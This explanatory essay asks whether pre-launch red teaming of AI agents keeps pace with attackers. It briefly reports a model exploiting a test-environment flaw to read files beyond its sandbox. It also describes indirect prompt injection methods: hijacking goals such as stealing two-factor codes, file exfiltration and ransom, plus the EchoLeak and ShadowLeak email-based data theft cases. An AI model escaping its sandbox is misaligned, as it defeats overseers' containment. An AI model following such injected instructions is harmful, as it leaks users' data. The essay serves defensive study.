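# Can adversarial testing before launch keep pace with attackers on AI systems?

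## What is adversarial testing before launch, and what would keeping pace mean?

Adversarial testing, or red teaming, is an authorised attempt to make a system fail in the ways an attacker would want. Armed forces used it first, computer security specialists then adopted it, and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now attack their own systems before releasing them. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that the practice has narrowed from an exercise in critical thinking to a search for flaws in individual models.

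Much of this testing now concerns AI agents. An AI agent is a language model (a program that produces text by predicting it one piece at a time) connected to tools that let it read data and take actions for a user. If an agent fails, it may send, delete or buy something rather than just produce bad text, as a chatbot would.

In an invented example, a small firm connects an office agent to its employees' email, calendars and shared files. An employee might ask the agent to summarize the morning's mail or send a client the latest contract. To do this job, the agent has to read whatever arrives in the inbox, and anyone can send email there.

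Hostile text can reach the office agent through the emails it reads. The model receives its maker's instructions, the employee's request and the emails as one continuous input, and it may treat a sentence in an email as an instruction. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions in this way. It is indirect when the text is in content the agent reads, such as a message, an attachment, a web page or a document that a supplier can edit. The attacker needs no password or direct access to the agent, and the employee using it is the victim. A jailbreak, by contrast, is input from a user that gets a model to do what its maker trained it to refuse.

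The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI systems, uses the term agent hijacking for indirect prompt injection that causes harmful actions. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes tests in which the attacker's aims included getting the agent to pass on a two-factor login code, to send a personalised fraudulent email to everyone the user was meeting that day, and to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. All of these attacks use powers that an office agent might well have for legitimate work.

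### The steps of a test campaign

Testers start a campaign by stating what the attacker wants and can do. For the office agent, they might assume an outsider who wants client documents, can send any number of emails, cannot log in, and does not know how the firm has set up its files. Assuming a different attacker changes the test, because a supplier who can edit a shared folder has another way in, and a dishonest employee has several.

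Next the testers build a safe copy, with an invented mailbox, dummy files and an email tool that records messages without delivering them. CAISI used AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank, each with its own imitation tools. CAISI added an isolated computing environment that stood in for the user's machine, to test whether an attacker could get an agent to run a malicious program. Testers also need to check that the isolation holds. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that an outside partner had seen its Mythos 5.1 model exploit a flaw in a test environment and read files beyond it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

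The testers then plant hostile content where the assumed attacker could plant it, and give the agent an ordinary task that leads it there. They can replay a fixed list of known attacks, which makes it a static test, or write new ones for the system they are testing. This choice can greatly change the result. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks against the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They developed the attacks on some of the simulated office tasks and measured them on others they had held back, so that the score would not just reflect tailoring to particular tasks. The strongest existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81%. The model is old, so the figures are no guide to current agents, but they show how much a test result can depend on the effort put into the attack.

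The testers also need a rule for what counts as success, preferably before they begin. CAISI counted a hijack only if the agent completed the attacker's task. In the office example, an attack would count if the copy's outgoing mail contained a client file addressed to an outsider, which anyone can check. Other failures are harder to judge. If a hostile email leads the agent to write a slanted summary, a person or another model has to decide whether it is slanted enough to count.

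Results are usually summarized as an attack success rate, which is easy to misread because it can mean either the share of attempts that work or the share of test scenarios in which the attack works. When CAISI's staff tried five attacker's tasks once each, the average success rate was 57%. When they allowed 25 attempts at each attack, it rose to 80%. (If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost certainly have worked, so some tasks must have been much harder than others.) For an agent that reads email, the rate for repeated attempts seems more relevant, since an attacker can easily send more messages. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, add that the rate may differ from one session to the next and warn against comparing different applications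 on the rate alone.

Ranking the findings requires considering potential damage as well as success rate. In CAISI's results, file theft had a low success rate, but CAISI still regarded it as something to guard against because the damage would be so large. Running a malicious program had both a high success rate and high potential damage. Duplicates also make findings harder to assess. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, points out that a larger number of findings may be the same attack repeated. A report of 3,000 successful attacks on the office agent might therefore describe as few as three distinct problems.

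Finally, the maker repairs what it can, and the testers attack again. A repair might be further training of the model, a filter on incoming text, or a change to the product, such as asking the employee to approve any file that leaves the firm. The second round should include both old and new attacks, along with some ordinary work to check that the agent can still do its job. Retesting matters because a repair can make the agent less secure. Zorz also reports a case in which training on more prompt injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. Srivastava and colleagues treat testing and repair as a cycle to repeat, especially when the structure of the application changes.

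### Who tests what

The same campaign can target the model alone, the whole product, or a company's own installation of the product. The product includes the model and its tools, permissions, filters and screens. An installation also has the company's real sharing rules and its own decisions about which information must never leave the company.

A result for one target does not carry over to another. For example, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), Microsoft's open-source testing toolkit PyRIT tests how a model responds to hostile input and can carry on an attack over many turns, but it does not itself run an agent's tools or enforce permissions. A tool like this could show that the office agent's model would agree to send a client file to a stranger. Finding out whether the firm's mail system would have let the file out requires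 a test of the product or the installation. Majumdar and colleagues think current practice focuses too much on models and overlooks what happens when models, users and their surroundings interact.

The laboratories that train and sell AI models do most of the testing themselves. Anthropic's safety report of June 2026 has separate sections on outside red teaming, on attackers who adapt to its defences across several products, and on a live bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they report. Government institutes such as CAISI and its British counterpart also test models, often with the laboratories. Contractors supply attackers for hire. VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared what developers publish about their security testing. Developers named the British institute and the firms Gray Swan, Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode among their outside testers. These groups also work together.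 CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public competition that Gray Swan hosted and that CAISI, the British institute and several laboratories then helped to analyse.

Testing the installation is mostly the customer's job. No laboratory knows which of the office agent's folders hold payroll data, or that one client's contract forbids sending drafts by email. The customer can hire a contractor, but has to supply the rules that the contractor will try to make the agent break. Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, describes how Gray Swan gave each agent in a test its own set of policies, such as a ban on leaking company data or a limit on the discounts a support agent may offer. Srivastava and colleagues similarly argue that attacks used to test a bank's chatbot should be about banking, because a score from unrelated attacks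 can mislead.

### Why a prompt injection weakness is not an ordinary zero-day

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker knows about it or has a fix. In ordinary software, it is usually a specific error. In SQL injection, for example, an old and well-understood website flaw, a visitor types something into a form and the database behind the site runs it as a command. Programmers fix this with a parameterised query, which passes the input to the database in a way that prevents it from being read as a command. After that, rewording the input doesn't help the attacker.

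In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the resemblance between the two attacks is dangerous. A database handles data and instructions separately, so a programmer can enforce the boundary between them. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts what text comes next. Training a model to prefer its maker's instructions, or marking outside content as data, makes attacks less likely to work but doesn't create a real boundary. Blocking known phrases is even weaker, since an attacker has "infinite ways to rephrase" the same demand. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed, and that organisations should plan for residual risk, the risk that remains after testing, repairs and other safeguards.

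So the term zero-day only partly fits prompt injection. The maker of the office agent already knows that hostile emails can mislead it, but doesn't know which wordings will work next week, and a repair for one may do little against the others. The contrast with ordinary software is limited, though, because people don't always apply a clean repair when one exists. According to David C, SQL injection appeared in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010.

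The difference also affects record-keeping. Security teams track known flaws in ordinary software through a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each flaw an identifier. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Contributors should decide whether two reports describe one flaw or two by asking whether a maker could fix each independently. That test works well for programming errors but is hard to apply to a model's tendency that thousands of different wordings can bring out.

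The CVE rules don't exclude AI, and they forbid contributors to decide whether a flaw gets an entry by the type of technology alone. In practice, many AI weaknesses still get no entry. OpenAI (2025) leaves jailbreaks and policy bypasses outside its CVE policy, and generally assigns no identifier to problems on its own servers. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against entries for models because an entry should help users find and fix a discrete flaw, and recording that a model is open to hostile prompts would only restate something true of all models. NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for a model that someone has deliberately corrupted through its training data.

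Flaws in products sometimes get CVE entries. In June 2025 SecurityWeek reported on CVE-2025-32711, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant similar to the invented one. An attacker could have used it to extract sensitive information without any action by the user. Microsoft rated it critical and repaired it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. A year later ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* described another flaw in the same product, which involved prompt injection. It also had a CVE number and was repaired on Microsoft's side. This is consistent with the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, in which the programme's AI working group places most issues in the applications of models. A count of CVE entries will therefore include some flawed products but miss most of the underlying tendency.

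### Three questions that define keeping pace

Whether testing keeps pace with attackers depends on whether testers find flaws before attackers do, whether makers repair those flaws before anyone exploits them, and whether the harm is limited when both fail. All three can be measured, though some much better than others.

The natural measure of discovery is the share of known flaws that came to light through testing rather than through an incident. For prompt injection, it makes sense to count kinds of attack rather than wordings, because the same attack can be worded in countless ways. The measure probably overstates testers' success, because testers publish what they find while attackers have good reason to keep their findings secret.

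Repair keeps pace if the maker fixes a reported flaw, and the fix survives a new round of attacks, before the first known misuse. Finding flaws faster does not by itself speed up repair. At a July forum on ordinary software held by the CVE Program (2026), participants described AI tools that produce more reports than maintainers can comfortably handle, and stressed that the capacity to fix flaws has to grow along with the capacity to find them. With prompt injection, a repair usually lowers the attack success rate without bringing it to zero, so a maker who announces a repair should give the remaining rate and the number of attempts behind it. Even a low success rate matters when an attacker can try many times. If each hostile email had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success, an attacker who sent a thousand would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

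To measure how well the harm is limited, testers assume that the attack has worked and check what the agent could then do, including how many files it could reach, who it could send them to without approval, and how soon somebody would notice. David C puts the worst case at whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and passes on a rule from a discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing information from some party should have no more privileges than that party. Under this rule, the office agent could not send client files while it was reading a stranger's email. The older principle of least privilege, which gives each part of a system only the access it needs, also limits the harm. A US government notice in the Federal Register (2026) mentions it among the safeguards that organisations have begun to apply to agents.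 The firm can check such limits without guessing what the next hostile email will look like.

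## Are attackers exploiting AI systems before the flaws are known?

In at least one case, criminals appear to have used AI to build an attack on a software flaw that nobody had reported. Attackers have also got into AI products through ordinary programming errors and corrupted software packages. It is much harder to tell whether attackers are ahead of testers on prompt injection, because the attempts researchers have found are mostly crude and there is little evidence that they worked.

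News reports about "AI attacks" often mix three kinds of attack. An attacker can use AI against ordinary software, exploit an ordinary flaw in a product that contains AI, or attack the model's behaviour, for example by prompt injection. Suppose the small firm with the office agent lost its client files. If a thief had used a chatbot to find a flaw in the firm's mail server, red teaming the agent would not have helped. If the flaw had been in the software that runs the agent, a conventional security review might have caught it. Testing for prompt injection would matter only if a hostile message had led the agent to send the files out.

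### AI as a weapon against ordinary software

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a criminal group that was planning to attack many targets at once. The group had a script that exploited a zero-day flaw to bypass two-factor authentication (a second login check, such as a code sent to a phone) in a popular open-source tool for administering computers over the web. The attacker still needed a valid username and password.

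Google inferred the use of AI from the script, which contained tutorial-style explanations, unusually tidy formatting and a severity score that a model seems to have invented. Google has "high confidence" that a model helped both to find the flaw and to exploit it, and does not think the model was its own Gemini. These clues seem to be stronger evidence that a model wrote the code than that it found the flaw, because a person could discover a flaw and then ask a model to write the code. Google thinks a model helped find the flaw partly because of the type of flaw it was. A developer had written an exception into the program that contradicted its login rule. Conventional scanning tools look for crashes and mishandled input and tend to miss this sort of mistake, while language models are fairly good at noticing it.

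Google told the tool's maker about the flaw and says that this "may have prevented" the attack. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the maker has issued a patch and that the criminals' own errors probably hindered them. So the attackers found this flaw first, but there is no documented harm.

State-backed groups are also using AI to look for flaws. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, one of them, APT45, sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check whether attacks on them worked. Defenders use the same methods. Google's AI agent Big Sleep helped to find a vulnerability that attackers were about to use, and Google stopped them. These cases matter to anyone who runs an AI agent, even though they aren't evidence about prompt injection, because most of an agent product is ordinary software that attackers can search in the same way.

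### Ordinary flaws in AI products

Langflow and Flowise are open-source tools for building AI agents and other applications from ready-made parts. Attackers have exploited serious flaws in both, but the timing was very different.

The Langflow flaw became public on 17 March 2026. *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), by the cloud security company Sysdig, reports that attackers were exploiting it within 20 hours. According to SC Media, Sysdig saw the first scanning on 18 March, on decoy servers set up to attract attackers. Decoys help show when an attack began, but they provide little evidence of how many real companies lost anything. Langflow's developers fixed the flaw in version 1.9.0.

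Flowise's developers released a fix in September 2025. SecurityWeek reports that the security firm VulnCheck first saw attempts to exploit the flaw more than six months after it became public, though VulnCheck could have missed earlier attacks. The firm counted between 12,000 and 15,000 Flowise installations that anyone could reach over the internet, but it was unclear how many still ran a vulnerable version.

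An attack within twenty hours of disclosure is not unusual for ordinary software. SC Media cites the Zero Day Clock project, which found that by 2023, 44% of exploited flaws were first attacked within 24 hours of disclosure. The figure leaves out flaws that nobody exploited. In both the Langflow and Flowise cases, the first known attacks came after disclosure. On this evidence, the attackers did not find the flaws before the defenders did. They took advantage of the time users need to install an update, and attacked Langflow less than a day after disclosure.

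The evidence of harm is firmer for a different kind of attack, in which criminals tamper with software that developers already trust. In late March 2026, a group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility for compromising several open-source projects, including LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to models from different providers. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that TeamPCP planted a program that stole passwords and access keys, then made money from them through partnerships with ransomware and extortion gangs. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, worked on many resulting cases. Programs like LiteLLM are attractive targets because they handle companies' keys for AI services, but the method doesn't depend on AI, and TeamPCP also used it on other kinds of software.

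Other attackers have distributed malicious add-ons for OpenClaw, an open-source agent with extensive access to its user's computer. They presented the add-ons as useful "skills" but hid routines in them that could run unauthorised code. OpenClaw's public marketplace now scans every skill published there.

Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded that, in early 2026, attackers had made no breakthrough against the core security of the most advanced models and were relying on traditional methods to attack the software around them. Google is not neutral, because it sells such a model, but the incidents above fit its description. However, a hostile email can mislead an office agent without defeating the model's core security, because it only has to get the agent to take one unwanted action that the agent already has permission to take.

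### Attacks on the model's behaviour

Attackers leave traces when they put prompt injections on public web pages, and several teams have searched for them. In April 2026 Google published the results of a search of Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Google's researchers first searched for phrases typical of prompt injection. Most of the matches were harmless, because many came from articles or research papers about the subject. The researchers then used Gemini to check whether the text belonged naturally on the page, and people reviewed the remaining matches.

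Many of the remaining injections were pranks, such as hidden instructions for AI assistants to change their tone. Some website owners wanted to shape assistants' summaries of their pages, promote their business over others or keep AI agents away. A small number of injections were meant to steal data, and some were meant to make an agent delete the files on its user's machine. Google judged these attempts unsophisticated and did not find attackers making much use of the data theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

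Google repeated the search on several snapshots and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. This increase is hard to interpret because Google did not give the underlying counts, which could have risen from 50 to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. The search also missed most social media, pages behind a login and any injection with unusual wording. It could not have found malicious emails or shared documents, which are the main ways to reach the office agent.

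In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot for almost 4,000 phrases, and added results from two search engines for internet-connected machines. They confirmed 15,387 injections, about half of the initial matches. The Common Crawl injections were on 9,676 pages, or roughly eight per million addresses searched. Site operators had placed about 80% of these themselves.

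Most of the injections in the study have little to do with theft. The largest group, 8,894 injections, was meant to disrupt the AI system reading the page, typically by making it produce nonsense. Others instructed AI systems not to reuse personal or copyrighted material, or were meant to expose automated visitors. Only 13 were designed to extract confidential information, and nine of those targeted the AI system's own instructions. Khodayari and colleagues see the main conflict as between website owners and the companies that automatically collect their content.

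They also tested whether 100 of the injections work. They asked 13 models to summarise the pages in four formats, which made 5,200 runs. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The closed commercial models followed it in 5 of their 800 runs. These rates probably understate the danger to an agent, because the models had no tools, some runs failed only because the page was too long for the model, and the injections were whatever site owners had happened to write. In CAISI's tests, newly written attacks did far better than existing ones, so a determined attacker could probably improve on these too.

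A March 2026 report by Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes more worrying attempts, in twelve cases from live websites. In one, an attacker used hidden text to try to make an agent send them $5,000. In others, the aim was to get agents to buy running shoes, make a donation, delete a database, recommend a fake betting site or rate a job candidate as highly qualified. Forcepoint, another security company, lists ten more injections found through its monitoring in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, including attempts at financial fraud and at stealing the keys that programs use to access online services.

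In the most elaborate case, from December 2025, scammers selling "military glasses" at a fake discount hid instructions in their page to make an AI ad reviewer approve it. Unit 42 found 24 injection attempts in a page of this kind, which suggests a patient attacker with a commercial motive. But it knows of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against an ad checker in actual use.

Unit 42 says that attackers are "actively" weaponising prompt injection, while Google says that they are experimenting. Part of the difference is labelling. Unit 42 grades each case by what the attacker wanted, because it has limited means of telling which attacks work. A hidden instruction for an agent to delete its database therefore counts as critical, even if no agent ever obeyed it. Google found destructive commands too, but thought them unlikely to succeed and attributed most to experiments or pranks.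 Google's reading seems better supported for most of what is on the web, though the scam advertisement is harder to dismiss.

Criminals are also starting to sell tools for prompt injection. *Notes from Underground* (July 2026), by the email security company Proofpoint, found subscriptions on criminal forums from about $150 a month. The tools generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. The invitations are particularly relevant to the office agent because a calendar may add one automatically, and the agent may then read it even if the employee never accepts it. News reports in August, such as Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), rely on Proofpoint's research and are not separate evidence.

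An advertisement for a tool doesn't show that the tool works. Proofpoint calls the techniques experimental and doubts that an agent would process one of the PDF versions as intended. It says most reporting on prompt injection still comes from research and speculation. It suggests that criminals have had little reason to change their methods because deceiving people works so well, but it expects this to change as companies deploy more AI applications.

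### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, the 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is the best-known case in which researchers seem to have found the problem before attackers did. Aim Security, a start-up that sells protection for AI systems, spent about three months working out how Copilot operates and found that an outsider could email an employee an ordinary-looking message with hidden instructions. Copilot would read the email in the course of its work, collect sensitive internal data and send it outside the company.

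According to Goldman's *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (2025), Aim discovered the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Microsoft tried a first fix in April but found further problems in May. Aim waited until the flaw was completely fixed and published its findings on 11 June. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that five months was a very long time to fix a flaw like this, and that it took so long partly because the right teams had to be involved and the problem explained to them. Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) dates the fixes on Microsoft's servers to May, so they may have taken slightly less than five months.

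Microsoft said the flaw had not affected its customers, and Field Effect found no evidence of real-world exploitation. That had not changed by August 2026, when *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviewed the case. The case counts as a success for outside testing, although Copilot was already on the market. Microsoft's testing before launch had not removed the flaw, and anyone else who found it before the repair could have used it.

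EchoLeak was one of many such finds. In August 2025 the independent researcher Johann Rehberger published roughly one report a day on prompt injection flaws in AI tools. In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison (2025) lists ChatGPT, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Google Jules among the affected products, and points out that people had been discussing prompt injection for almost three years by then. An attacker therefore only had to find a version that worked on a particular product.

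The table sets out who found each flaw first, as far as anyone knows, and whether there is documented harm.

| Case | What the attack targets | Who found the flaw first | Documented harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-factor login bypass, May 2026 | Ordinary software, with help from AI | Criminals | None; Google may have prevented it |
| Langflow, March 2026 | Ordinary flaw in an AI product | Disclosure came before the first known attack | Attacks within 20 hours; losses unclear |
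| Flowise, 2025–26 | Ordinary flaw in an AI product | Disclosure came before the first known attack | Attempts after more than six months; losses unclear |
| LiteLLM and other projects, March 2026 | Trusted software packages | Criminals, who tampered with the packages | Yes: stolen credentials, which the group turned into money |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Model behaviour, in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Researchers at Aim Security | None known |
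| Scam advertisement, December 2025 | Model behaviour, in AI ad checkers | General weakness already public | Attempt only; no confirmed success |
| Injections on public web pages, 2025–26 | Model behaviour, in any AI system that reads the page | General weakness already public | Many attempts; no confirmed losses |

### Why missing evidence is weak evidence

The last three rows of the table could mean that attackers have achieved very little with prompt injection, or that successful attacks are hard to detect. There are good reasons to think many successful attacks would go unnoticed.

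One reason is that the victim may have no record of the theft. ShadowLeak, another flaw that researchers found in 2025, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to a Gmail account. A hostile email could make the feature look for sensitive messages and send their contents to an attacker. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that the outgoing request came from the provider's own servers, so it could be absent from the user's browser and from the monitoring on the company's computers. As with EchoLeak, there is no public evidence of victims, but a company could not rule out a theft by checking its own logs.

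Even with complete records, an attack can look like normal work. The office agent is allowed to open client files and send email, and a log would show it doing both. Someone would have to notice that the employee had never asked for that email, then trace it to a message the agent had read earlier. Gruss told Goldman that the EchoLeak attack also made Copilot hide where its instructions had come from. The provider may be better placed to investigate, but then everyone else has to rely on its word. Microsoft's assurance about EchoLeak may well be right, but outsiders have no obvious way to check it.

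The web searches also have gaps. Google, Forcepoint, and Khodayari and colleagues all started from familiar phrases, so they were more likely to find people who copied a well-known injection than an attacker who wrote a new one. Khodayari and colleagues add that a malicious site could show its injection only to certain AI agents and serve a harmless page to everyone else, including Common Crawl.

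Whether the public hears about data thefts from AI systems depends heavily on the chance of detection. Suppose that 50 companies had lost data through prompt injection, and that each theft had an independent 1% chance of becoming publicly known. The chance that none of them would be known is about 60%. If each theft had a 20% chance of becoming known, that figure would fall to about one in 70,000. Nobody knows the real detection rate, and it probably differs a great deal between products.

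The lack of reports is some evidence against a large and profitable wave of prompt injection attacks, which would probably have come to light by the summer of 2026. Criminals who steal data on a large scale usually try to sell it or demand a ransom, and this tends to expose the theft, as it did with TeamPCP. Proofpoint, which was watching the criminal forums, saw mostly tools in development. A few careful thefts from chosen targets, by attackers who did not want to advertise them, are much harder to rule out.

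## Why attack your own system first instead of waiting for incidents?

If successful prompt injections often go unnoticed, a company that waits for an incident before it looks for flaws could lose data for months and learn nothing from it. This is one reason for a company to attack its own system first. The full argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Attackers are already searching for flaws in AI systems and in the software around them.
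2. The first successful attack may be very costly.
3. Detection mainly recognises attacks that resemble earlier ones, so it may miss the first attack of a new kind.
4. A defender can start searching before launch, and has better access to the system than an outsider.
5. Therefore, the defender should search first and repair what the search turns up.

There is good evidence, including cases Google has described, that attackers are searching ordinary software for flaws. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned in June that AI is making cyber threats faster, larger and more sophisticated. The evidence is weaker for prompt injection, though tools on sale in criminal forums suggest that some attackers are interested in it.

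The harm a first attack can do depends on what the system can reach. If a hostile email got a firm's office agent to send out a client's contracts, the firm could repair the agent afterwards but could not get the contracts back. An attack on a chatbot that only answers questions about opening hours would do much less harm, so its owner might reasonably wait for incidents.

The claim about detection is only partly true. A filter that looks for familiar phrases will probably miss a new wording, but a monitor that flags any client file being sent to an unfamiliar address does not depend on the wording. It will also flag some legitimate emails.

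Defenders have better access to the system than attackers do, but they lose much of that advantage at launch. Before launch, testers can try thousands of emails on a copy of the office agent and see how it responds to each, while there is still nothing to steal. After launch, an attacker can often buy the same product and study it in private, much as Aim Security studied Copilot before finding EchoLeak.

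### Who makes the argument

Many who argue for acting before an incident also sell products for doing so. Rapid7's *How AI is Rewriting the Zero-Day Playbook for Preemptive Security* (2026) calls for defenders to find and close attack paths before anyone exploits them, and presents several of the security company's products as the way to do it. Much of what these products do is show customers which of their computers run software with a newly announced flaw. That is useful, but it doesn't find flaws that nobody has reported.

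CodeWall, a London start-up, sells AI agents that attack a customer's systems as an outsider would. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, describes the agents as a "permanent capability" that would replace infrequent tests by people, according to SC Media UK's *CodeWall launches with $4 million to offer autonomous AI hacking agents*.

AI laboratories make the argument too. OpenAI (2026) wrote in July that models with advanced hacking skills should help security teams "find weaknesses before attackers do", and invited defenders to apply for access to its own such models. It also uses an automated attacker, GPT-Red, on its models before release. Sellers have a commercial interest in the argument, which doesn't make it wrong, but they have little incentive to question one of its assumptions, so that assumption deserves a close look.

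### Does the attacker lose the flaw?

The case for attacking your own system first depends on an attacker losing something when a defender finds and repairs a flaw. This happens if the attacker would have found the same flaw and has no equally good alternative. Otherwise the defender has spent effort on a repair that makes little difference.

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla raised this doubt about ordinary software. The paper imagines a well-meaning researcher who is the first person to find a flaw in a widely used program. The researcher can tell the maker, who publishes a repair, or keep quiet. Publishing the repair reveals the flaw to attackers before many users have installed it. Keeping quiet does no harm unless a criminal later finds the same flaw.

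Let *p* be the chance that a criminal rediscovers the flaw. Let *C*<sub>priv</sub> be the cost of attacks while only a few criminals know about it, and *C*<sub>pub</sub> the cost of attacks after publication. Telling the maker leads to a cost of *C*<sub>pub</sub>. Keeping quiet leads to an expected cost of *p*(*C*<sub>priv</sub> + *C*<sub>pub</sub>), because a flaw that criminals are using will eventually become public as well. Telling the maker therefore reduces the expected cost of attacks only if

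*p*(*C*<sub>priv</sub> + *C*<sub>pub</sub>) > *C*<sub>pub</sub>.

If *p* is 10%, the secret attacks must cost more than nine times as much as the public ones. Rescorla thought it unlikely that a period of secret use would add even 10% to the total cost, because widespread attacks tend to reveal the flaw. The model's assumption that every rediscoverer is a criminal favors disclosure.

Rescorla also asked whether finding flaws depletes the supply. If it does, people should find fewer flaws in a given version of a program as it ages. Rescorla grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, and found a clear decline only for 1999. Under the interpretation most favourable to flaw-finding, half of a program's flaws would be found in about two and a half years, but the data were also consistent with no decline at all.

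Rescorla's argument about the cost of publication is a weak objection to testing before launch. That cost, *C*<sub>pub</sub>, is high because people are already using the flawed program and are slow to update it. Before launch there are no users to attack, and the maker can repair the flaw without telling anyone. Even after launch, the maker of a hosted AI product can often repair it for everyone at once, as Microsoft did with Copilot. The doubt about supply is a stronger objection. If a product has so many flaws that attackers will always find another, repairing some before launch will not help much.

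### How often two people find the same flaw

When Rescorla defended the paper on a mailing list, a reader, Thor Lancelot Simon, objected that in his experience people tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla replied that the question needed more study. Several researchers have since tried to measure how often different people find the same bug.

*The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) was an early attempt to measure rediscovery, using Microsoft's security bulletins. Two larger studies followed in 2017. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report for the research organisation RAND, examined more than 200 programs that a private group had for exploiting zero-day flaws, and checked how many of the flaws other people had since made public. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than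 2,600 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and the OpenSSL encryption library, and counted a rediscovery when two different parties had reported the same flaw.

| Study | What it compared | Share that someone else also found |
|---|---|---|
| Ozment | Finders whom Microsoft credited, 2002–04 | Just under 8% |
| Ablon and Bogart | A private group's flaws and public disclosures, 2002–16 | 0.87% in 90 days; 5.76% in a year; 40% over 14 years |
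| Herr and colleagues | Separate reports of flaws in four products | 12.7% overall; Chrome 10.8%, Firefox 14%, Android 21.9% |

Part of the difference comes from the time allowed. In the RAND data, the rate rises from under 1% over 90 days to 40% over 14 years. Who is searching also matters. Ablon and Bogart suggest that people who want flaws for private use look for different ones, and use different methods, than people who intend to report them. The searchers in the other 2017 study were reporting flaws in the same products, so their findings should overlap more.

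The result of Rescorla's calculation depends heavily on which of these rates is used. At a rediscovery rate of 12.7%, disclosure is worthwhile if secret attacks do about seven times as much damage as public ones. At 5.76%, they have to do about 16 times as much, and at 40%, only one and a half times as much. The 14-year rate of 40% may be the most relevant for software that stays in use for a long time, although the maker might also find the flaw in some other way over such a period.

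None of the studies quite measures how often a criminal or a spy finds a flaw that a tester has found, which is what a defender wants to know. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes this point about the RAND report and adds that the report's small dataset may not be typical. None of these figures include attackers who find a flaw and keep quiet about it.

The figures also predate current AI tools, which could raise the rediscovery rate if many people point similar models at the same code. Rediscoveries already tended to cluster in time. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% came within a month of the first disclosure. Herr and colleagues also mention Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL that went unnoticed for three years before two teams found it within days of each other.

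### Sparse and dense flaws

The value of a repair depends heavily on how many flaws remain. Suppose a product has five serious flaws, equally easy to find, and testers repair four. If an attacker already knew one of the five at random, there is an 80% chance that the testers repaired it. An attacker who starts searching after the repairs will need about five times as long to find a flaw as before, because only one is left.

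Flaws in the first product are sparse. Now suppose that another product has dense flaws, with 1,000 of the same kind, and that testers repair 100. That is 25 times as many repairs as in the first product, but an attacker who knew one flaw has only a 10% chance of losing it. An attacker who knew three has a 99.9% chance that at least one still works. Finding a new flaw will take only about 11% longer than before.

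Rediscovery rates roughly indicate whether flaws are dense or sparse. If two teams each found 100 of 1,000 flaws at random, they would have only about ten in common. A low rate suggests dense flaws, but it can also mean that the teams looked in different places. Ablon and Bogart add that the flaws may be very hard to find. Repairing such a flaw would also be less valuable, since few attackers would have found it anyway.

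Some flaws are easier to find than others. Rescorla thought that a program might have some obvious flaws that people keep rediscovering and a large stock of obscure ones that searching hardly reduces. If so, the first round of testing is much more useful than the tenth, because it removes the flaws that an attacker with little skill or patience would have used, even if a determined attacker can still find others.

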